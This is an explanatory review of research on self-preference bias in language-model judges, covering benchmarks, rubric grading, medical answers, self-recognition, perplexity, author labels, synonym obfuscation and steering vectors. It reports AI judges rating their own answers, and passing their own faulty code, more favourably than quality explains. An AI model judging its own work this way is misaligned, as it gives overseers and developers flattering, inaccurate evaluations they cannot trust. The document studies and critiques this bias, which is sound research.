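If two answers are equally good, a fair judge should not favour its own. Yang and colleagues built pairs of equally good answers from 20 models' responses to 100 general prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

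Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge firmly chose a designated answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest preference for other models' answers:

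LongCat: 74.1% − 43.4% = +30.7 points

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Seven judges failed a basic check by picking the better answer less than 80% of the time when the two answers' scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the thirteen that passed, eleven still showed a preference, six for their own answers and five for other models', and two showed almost none.

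The pairs may not have been equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers, so the cut-off is finer than their scores can support. Human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, which gives it some support, especially as the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If a judge favours bullet points, the designated answer wins when it is the one with bullet points and loses when it is the other one. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever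 style it favours. It corrects for inconsistent verdicts but can't show whether unrelated judges would have chosen LongCat's answers just as often. Some of LongCat's 30.7 points could come from the general appeal of its answers, and some of Claude's −22.9 could come from a style that few judges favour.

The researchers also tested a remedy on four models with high self-preference. The judge compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of scoring each answer separately, and the answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still pick out clearly better answers. But much of the average reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. Asking judges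 to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Grading one criterion at a time

A rubric with yes-or-no criteria should leave less room for a judge's general impression of a text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve judges. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

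bias ratio = share of own failures passed / share of unrelated models' failures passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The first benchmark, IFEval, has instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, consists of coding problems, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test. Most judges were significantly biased on this benchmark, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.2.

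That ratio overstates the effect, because it divides by a small rate. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it seldom passed other models' faulty code. A judge that passes 20% of its own faulty code and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, as does one that passes 2% and 0.1%, but the second would distort a ranking far less.

GPT-5's mistakes might also be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to spot. To check, the researchers grouped the code by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed it. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 6.0 overall but only 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty seems to explain much of the bias for gpt-oss-120b, but not for GPT-5.

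Three further checks tested possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a judge's short and long answers | The bias grew with length on code and health answers |
| Familiar wording | Compare only texts with low perplexity for the judge | The ratio was still 1.48 on code and 1.03 on health answers |
| Self-recognition | Ask the judge whether it wrote the text | On code, the ratio was 1.88 for own texts it recognised and 0.72 for the rest |

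The nine judges in the perplexity check showed little self-preference on health answers, so only the code result is very informative. It suggests that familiar wording doesn't fully explain self-preference. The recognition result is stronger but still a correlation. The code a judge recognises may also be the code that most closely follows its usual approach, including its usual mistakes.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they graded criteria separately. A majority vote of five judges from different developers also reduced self-preference, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2. Some bias remains because judges tend to pass the same faulty answers.

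### Health answers and their judges

Medical conversations are closer to ordinary writing because their rubrics cover tone as well as facts. Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria written by people. They had no program to check the answers, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for instruction-following, which is easier to verify.

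Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the need for a standard by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure compares the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

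If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2 places. The average bias was +1.22, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Moving up one place in a list of eight means winning one more of seven head-to-head comparisons, so 1.22 places equals about 17 percentage points in win rate. That is far more than the 1.9-point premium in the product, paper and film experiment.

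Two other measures gave very different impressions of the same judges:

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The score bias compares a judge's score for its own answer with the other judges' scores for that answer. It makes GPT-5.6 Terra look harsh on itself, but a judge that scores everyone strictly will have a negative score bias even if it ranks its own answer first. The win rate ignores how the other judges rated the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all others, but the other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers that highly.

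Rank bias avoids both problems, but it is limited because a judge can't rank its own answers higher than first. The figures imply that the other judges placed Claude's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been much more than one place, and it was +0.97. Ansari and colleagues conclude that self-preference doesn't follow answer quality, but this limit makes that hard to judge for the best model.

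Much of the effect may be same-family preference. The study included two models from each of four developers, and judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. Let o be a judge's preference for its own answer and s its preference for the answer by the other model in its family, both relative to the six unrelated judges. The two published averages then give:

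(o + s) / 2 = 1.27

o − s / 7 = 1.22

A rough estimate suggests that judges favoured the other model from the same developer almost as much as they favoured themselves, by about 1.16 places compared with 1.39.

The judges' bias towards their own answers changed little when they had no rubric or were told which model had written each answer. Without a rubric, the bias averaged +1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 places when the models weren't named and 1.15 when they were, so judges don't need a label to favour their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as the conversation got longer.

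Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. When judges score the same answer, they disagree in ways that favour themselves, but this comparison doesn't show which judge is closer to a doctor's view.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree even about the same models:

| Judge | With answers of equal quality | With wrong answers or failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Favoured other models' answers by 22.9 points | Passed its own faulty code 1.78 times as often as unrelated models' |
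| Llama 3.3 70B | Favoured other models' answers by 15.1 points | Favoured its own wrong multiple-choice answers by 23.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Favoured its own answers by 15.2 points | No significant self-preference on code (ratio 1.03) |

One reason is that the tests measure different things. In an equal-quality pair, both answers are usually acceptable, so the choice depends largely on preference. When the answer is wrong, the judge has to detect its own mistake. A model could easily favour other styles over its own and still miss its own errors, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do.

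The measures can also move in opposite directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the rate at which judges chose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results once they subtracted the baseline, and the Qwen models seemed to become more biased. In the rubric study, explicit reasoning settings raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its bias ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. Suppose reasoning cuts the share of its own failures that a judge passes from 20% to 8%, and the share of other models' failures that it passes from 20% to 5%. The judge then makes far fewer mistakes in its own favour, but its bias ratio rises from 1 to 1.6. This helps a user who wants accurate verdicts, though the higher ratio may still matter when comparing closely matched models.

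Only some of these studies compare several judges on the same text, which controls for the general appeal of a judge's own writing. Even then, including a closely related model in the comparison group will make the judge look less biased.

A single figure for a model's self-preference therefore means little without the task and the baseline. There is good evidence that some recent judges favour their own answers more than quality explains, most clearly when they have to recognise their own mistakes, but no good evidence that all judges do so on every task or by a similar amount.

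### Tone, tact and persuasion

These controls work best when answers are objectively right or wrong. An email to Dave, the engineer in HR Simulator who doesn't want to return to the office, has no answer key. Two emails may both fail to persuade him, one because it is cold and the other because it promises a crib he doesn't need. The test with other models' wrong answers would treat both emails as equally wrong, but one could still be better than the other.

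Using a panel of models in place of the answer key can hide a bias that the models share. If the panel has a general preference for warm, polished model prose, it will score Claude's rewrite above the player's blunt draft. A judge that agrees with the panel will then look unbiased, because the control counts the shared preference as quality. A blunt human email that the panel scores as equal to the rewrite probably has better content, to make up for its tone. The résumé study avoided this problem in one of its tests by asking people which summary was better.

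Rewriting both texts in one style is also less useful here. We can change the tone of a maths solution without changing the answer, but in an email about childcare and office attendance, the tone is a large part of what the recipient responds to. Rewriting both emails in the same style would remove the difference that the judge is supposed to assess.

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that their findings should still carry over, because self-preference is caused by the model, not the task. They also note that subjective tasks often have parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. A judge can use a rubric to check whether the email states the attendance policy correctly and mentions three days a week. But a rubric can't settle whether a reminder of someone's salary is persuasive or condescending, which is what the stronger and weaker judges in the email study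 disagreed about.

Comparing several judges on the same text applies to more kinds of writing, because it doesn't require a correct answer. If Claude ranks its own email to Dave higher than unrelated judges do, something about Claude as a judge explains the difference. But if all the judges rank the email above a human-written one, only the reactions of people like Dave can show whether they are right.

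## Experiments on the causes of self-preference

Some judges favour their own text more than its quality explains, even when nobody tells them who wrote it. They may recognise their own writing, or they may favour text they can easily predict. A label naming the author can also change a verdict. Researchers have tested these possible causes by changing one at a time and measuring the effect on the judge's preferences.

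### Training judges to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two datasets. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked it, in separate prompts, which summary it had written and which was better. "Recognise" here means only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, and doesn't imply any sense of self.

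GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two GPT models. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and they also preferred their own most strongly when the other summary was written by a human.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, giving the correct author each time. Afterwards, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Although the training didn't involve judging quality, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

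### What the controls rule out

Training might have made the models write better summaries, which would deserve a higher score. To check, the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after training. The judges' average preference for the new ones was 46%, so better writing doesn't explain the result.

The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, choosing the one with more vowels, always answering "1", or answering at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as those trained on recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition training didn't create the link through a side effect. But if recognition and preference rise and fall together whatever the training, something else could be causing both.

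Position bias is one candidate. Before training, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 reversed 58%. As in the earlier example, averaging over both orders pulls such a model's scores towards 50%. Suppose that a model picks its own summary in 80% of the pairs it decides on content, both when asked which it wrote and when asked which is better. These are its scores if position decides 89% of pairs, and if training reduces that to 20%:

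0.89 × 0.50 + 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.53

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.74

The recognition and preference scores both rise by 21 points, although the model's underlying preference hasn't changed. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both questions, so it automatically falls near the middle of the line.

Shared opinions may also cause self-preference. A reader of an Effective Altruism Forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggested that a judge in effect answers the question itself and then compares its answer with the ones it was given. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models. A judge might therefore pick the summary that covers the points it considers important, whether it is asked which summary is better or which one it wrote.

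Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the causal claim but don't prove it. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so the models may have preferred some of their own summaries because those were better.

### Later tests of self-recognition

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues reported a less favourable result three months later in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help a model tell its own reply from others, much as a bank's security questions help identify a customer. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer.

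No model could consistently identify its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically choosing Claude's answers as its own. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, so the models seem to have chosen the best answer when asked which one they wrote.

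If so, a recognition test partly measures preference, and scores on the two tests will correlate even if neither recognition nor preference causes the other. This is less of a problem for the models that Panickssery and colleagues trained, because those models learned from texts labelled with their true authors and must have learned some real signs of authorship.

Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a given text, they were right 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500 words. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

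On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named GPT or Claude models, although these had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it "isn't released yet". A model can therefore fail this test because its knowledge of current models is out of date, even if it can detect that a text resembles its own writing.

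An experiment without names gave a more positive result. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But it gave similar probabilities for summaries by its base version, the model before its training as an assistant. The same model also wrote summaries in character, and it gave a probability of 89% for those it wrote as a librarian and 5% for those it wrote as a pirate.

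Llama may therefore have recognised the usual style of AI assistants rather than a style of its own. If other assistants share much of that style, recognising it might lead a judge to favour AI text in general. However, G. studied only whether Llama claimed to have written a text, not whether it rated the texts it claimed more highly.

### Familiarity and perplexity

A judge might prefer its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures this. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word, given everything before it. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

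perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is:

(2 × 4 × 2 × 4)^(1/4) = 64^(1/4) = 2.8

If the last word is a surprise, with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity doubles:

(2 × 4 × 2 × 64)^(1/4) = 1,024^(1/4) = 5.7

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether perplexity explains self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers by two models. They first measured self-preference with the equal opportunity gap, as in the résumé study. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's, a gap of 52 points.

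That gap probably overstates the bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so the 278 exceptions may include many close calls and careless votes. Even an unbiased judge would often disagree with those votes.

The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six original judges did so more strongly than people. Later Llama models showed the same pattern. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

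This suggests that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text, which a model's own text tends to be. But Wataoka and colleagues compared existing answers without changing their perplexity. Predictable answers may also be clearer, longer or more conventional, and judges could be responding to any of these qualities instead. The analysis also leaves out GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity.

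### A preference for model text without recognition

Familiarity could also explain why judges prefer model text in general. Models tend to produce high-probability words and are trained on much of the same material, so one model's text is often fairly predictable to another. Human writing is harder to predict, especially when it is blunt, as the email study found.

Here is an invented example in which a judge adds 0.1 points to a text's score each time its perplexity halves:

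| Text | Perplexity for the judge | Bonus over the human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft | 16 | 0 |
| Another model's version | 4 | 0.2 points |
| The judge's own version | 2 | 0.3 points |

If a judge gave any model's text at least 0.2 extra points and its own text another 0.1, we would see a strong preference for model text in general and a weaker additional preference for the judge's own text, even though the judge had not recognised who wrote any of it.

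The perplexity explanation fits the large shared preference and the small extra preference for a model's own text in the product experiment, but it remains an inference. All the answers in Chatbot Arena came from models, so Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test whether perplexity explains a preference for AI text over human text.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. In the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues, judges still favoured their own code when only low-perplexity texts were compared. Familiarity is also different from recognition. In G.'s experiment, famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence were very predictable to Llama, but it did not identify them as its own writing.

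Chae and colleagues offer further evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, so the wording of each element was the same for all of them. Their choices still differed enough for a simple program to identify which model had made them 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. If judges liked what was familiar, they should have preferred their own selections, but they showed no self-preference when the selections were unlabelled.

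That result depends partly on which judges the researchers counted. With all ten, a self-preference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale remained after the model-based controls. It fell to zero when the researchers excluded the two judges that barely distinguished between selections. They also found no significant self-preference among all ten when they let the effect vary by judge. The experiment is reasonable evidence that judges do not favour familiar ideas, but it provides little evidence about familiar wording, which was the same for everyone.

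A more direct test would make a text more familiar to the judge without changing the text. Researchers could train a judge on blunt human emails, which should lower its perplexity on similar emails, and check whether it then scores those emails higher.

### Labels that say "your own"

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested how labels affect a judge's ratings. They paired selections that the judge had rated almost equally when it didn't know the source. One selection in each pair was the judge's own. The judge then rated each selection separately with the label "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

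The advantage of the first label averaged 0.43 points, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. Comparing these scores with the earlier unlabelled ones shows which label was responsible:

| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
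| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges raised their scores for one label and lowered them for the other. Claude and DeepSeek mainly raised scores for their own label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for the other.

The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had then put into a common style. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

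These results support half of the recognition explanation, that a judge would probably score a text higher if it recognised the text as its own. They don't show that judges can recognise their own text without a label. The experiment also had no label naming a human author, so the lower scores for text labelled "another language model" could reflect lower scoring of AI text in general rather than of text from other models.

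Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran a related experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems, and varied what they told the models about their identity. GPT-4o showed no clear preference for its own name when they used it through OpenAI's developer interface without an instruction stating its identity. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, 91% to 94% of its matches favoured GPT over its rivals, compared with fewer than 1% when they told it that it was Gemini or Claude.

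The preference therefore followed the identity in the prompt. Matching words is very different from grading an essay, but the result suggests that tests without labels may find little self-preference because a judge that can't identify its own name can't favour text attributed to that name.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that stating the author barely changed models' ratings of their own work, but presenting the work as the model's earlier reply in the same conversation raised those ratings considerably.

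### Labels that say "AI"

Haverals and Martin found that all thirteen of their AI judges penalised text labelled as AI-written, each more strongly than people did on average. Neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", gave similar results, so the fame of the human author, Raymond Queneau, doesn't explain the penalty.

In a second experiment, fourteen models wrote passages and judged one another's against Queneau's. Without labels, they slightly preferred the AI passage, choosing it 54.5% of the time. They chose it 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when the labels were swapped so that the AI passage was marked as human.

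The science fiction passages in the first experiment show the two effects more clearly. Queneau filled his version with invented alien words, while GPT-4 moved the story to a space station and kept the language simple.

| Label on GPT-4's passage | AI judges choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 50% |
| AI | 46% | 61% |
| Human | 85% | 55% |

The AI judges clearly preferred GPT-4's passage to Queneau's when neither had a label. The AI label lowered preference for GPT-4's passage by 33 points, and the human label raised it by only 6. These figures come from 38 or 39 verdicts per condition, with three runs for each judge, so they illustrate the pattern but are imprecise.

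These findings are compatible because the judge responds to the wording and the label separately. The wording may raise the score because it is familiar or clear, while the label brings in what the model has learned about AI writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned people's prejudice against AI creativity from their training data and the human preferences used to train them. A writer could therefore get a higher score by having a model polish a text, then lose some or all of that gain by disclosing the model's help.

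The judges' explanations changed with the labels too. One exercise banned the letter "e", but GPT-4 used it nine times. The AI judges chose GPT-4's passage 29% of the time when it was labelled "AI" and 64% when it was labelled "human". Across the second experiment, about 30% of arguments about following the rules switched to supporting the other passage when the labels were swapped, compared with 9% of arguments about clarity. Labels may therefore matter less when a judge assesses clarity than when it assesses style or authenticity.

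People are sometimes more sensitive to labels than models are. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about the source biased people more than it biased LLMs when they judged faulty arguments.

Scores can also depend on which AI the label names. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier test by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Claude and Gemini were judging themselves. This looks more like an effect of reputation than of self-preference. Similarly, models in Bai and colleagues' study attributed good writing to GPT and Claude.

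### Hiding the author with small changes

If judges favour text they recognise, disguising it should make them fairer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges compared answers, each with a short explanation, to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

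In those cases, judges that picked an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. Replacing two words lowered recognition and made the judges more accurate. These are the results for four additional models:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, two words changed | Change in self-recognition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −1.2 |
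| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | −3.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | −3.3 |

The gains are modest, and three of the four judges still chose the wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The gains also aren't closely related to recognition. Mistral improved the most, although it recognised only 8% of its own answers before the change and about the same share after it.

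The synonyms might have made the answers worse, which would also lower the judge's preference for them. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had thirty people compare 500 answers before and after the change, and these people found no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng also found that the same changes affected judges less when they were assessing other models' answers. The judge's own wording therefore seems to matter, but the test can't show whether the cause is recognition or familiarity, because an unexpected synonym reduces both.

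Disguising a correct answer can also make a judge reject it. Across all cases with one correct answer, disguising answers raised accuracy for six of the nine judges, most for Llama 3.1 8B (5.4 points), and lowered it for the other three, most for DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 points).

The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and self-preference rose. Both answers were now in the judge's style, so they differed mainly in content, and the judge favoured the one it agreed with.

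That result seems to conflict with the restyling test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, where self-preference fell after a third model rewrote both answers in one style. But that rewriting left neither answer in the judge's usual wording, whereas Mahbub and Feng changed only the competitor's answer. The tasks also differed, and shared opinions probably matter more on questions with a single correct answer.

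### Changing the judge's internal activations

Researchers can also change the judge instead of the text. A model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour, then shift the activations in that direction by adding a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a vector that could make a Llama 3 model claim or deny having written a text.

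In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models voted on which was better. If Llama chose its own summary against their vote, the researchers counted the choice as biased. They built one kind of steering vector from the average difference between Llama's activations in unbiased and biased cases, and another by searching for a vector that would reverse its biased verdicts. They also tried retraining Llama to follow the other models' votes.

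The table shows how often each method changed Llama's verdict. The vectors here come from comparisons without author labels.

| Method | Biased choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from search | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would change every verdict in the first column and none in the others. The first vector reversed nearly all the biased choices, but also 87% of Llama's justified choices of its own summary. It seems to have pushed Llama away from its own summaries whether or not they were better. Retraining corrected only half of the biased choices but did much less damage. A prompt that warned Llama about its bias corrected none of them.

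The human check raises a more basic doubt. People agreed with the three models' votes in 80% of all cases, but in only 44% of those that the researchers had classed as biased. In the rest, people sided with Llama's original choice. If the first vector reversed both kinds equally often, then for every 100 supposedly biased choices it would have corrected about 43 and spoiled about 54:

0.97 × 44 = 43

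0.97 × 56 = 54

The 97% therefore measures how well the vector changes Llama's verdicts, and not how much fairer it makes them.

Both remedies also target a judge's preference for its own text over another model's, which is not the main problem for a person competing with model text. Suppose a 50-word model answer has a perplexity of 4, and two synonyms each lower a word's probability from 1/4 to 1/64. Ignoring any effect on the words that follow, the new perplexity is:

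4 × (16 × 16)^(1/50) = 4.5

With two words changed, the answer would still be far more familiar to the judge than a human draft with a perplexity of 16. If familiarity causes the shared preference for model text, the change would barely reduce it.
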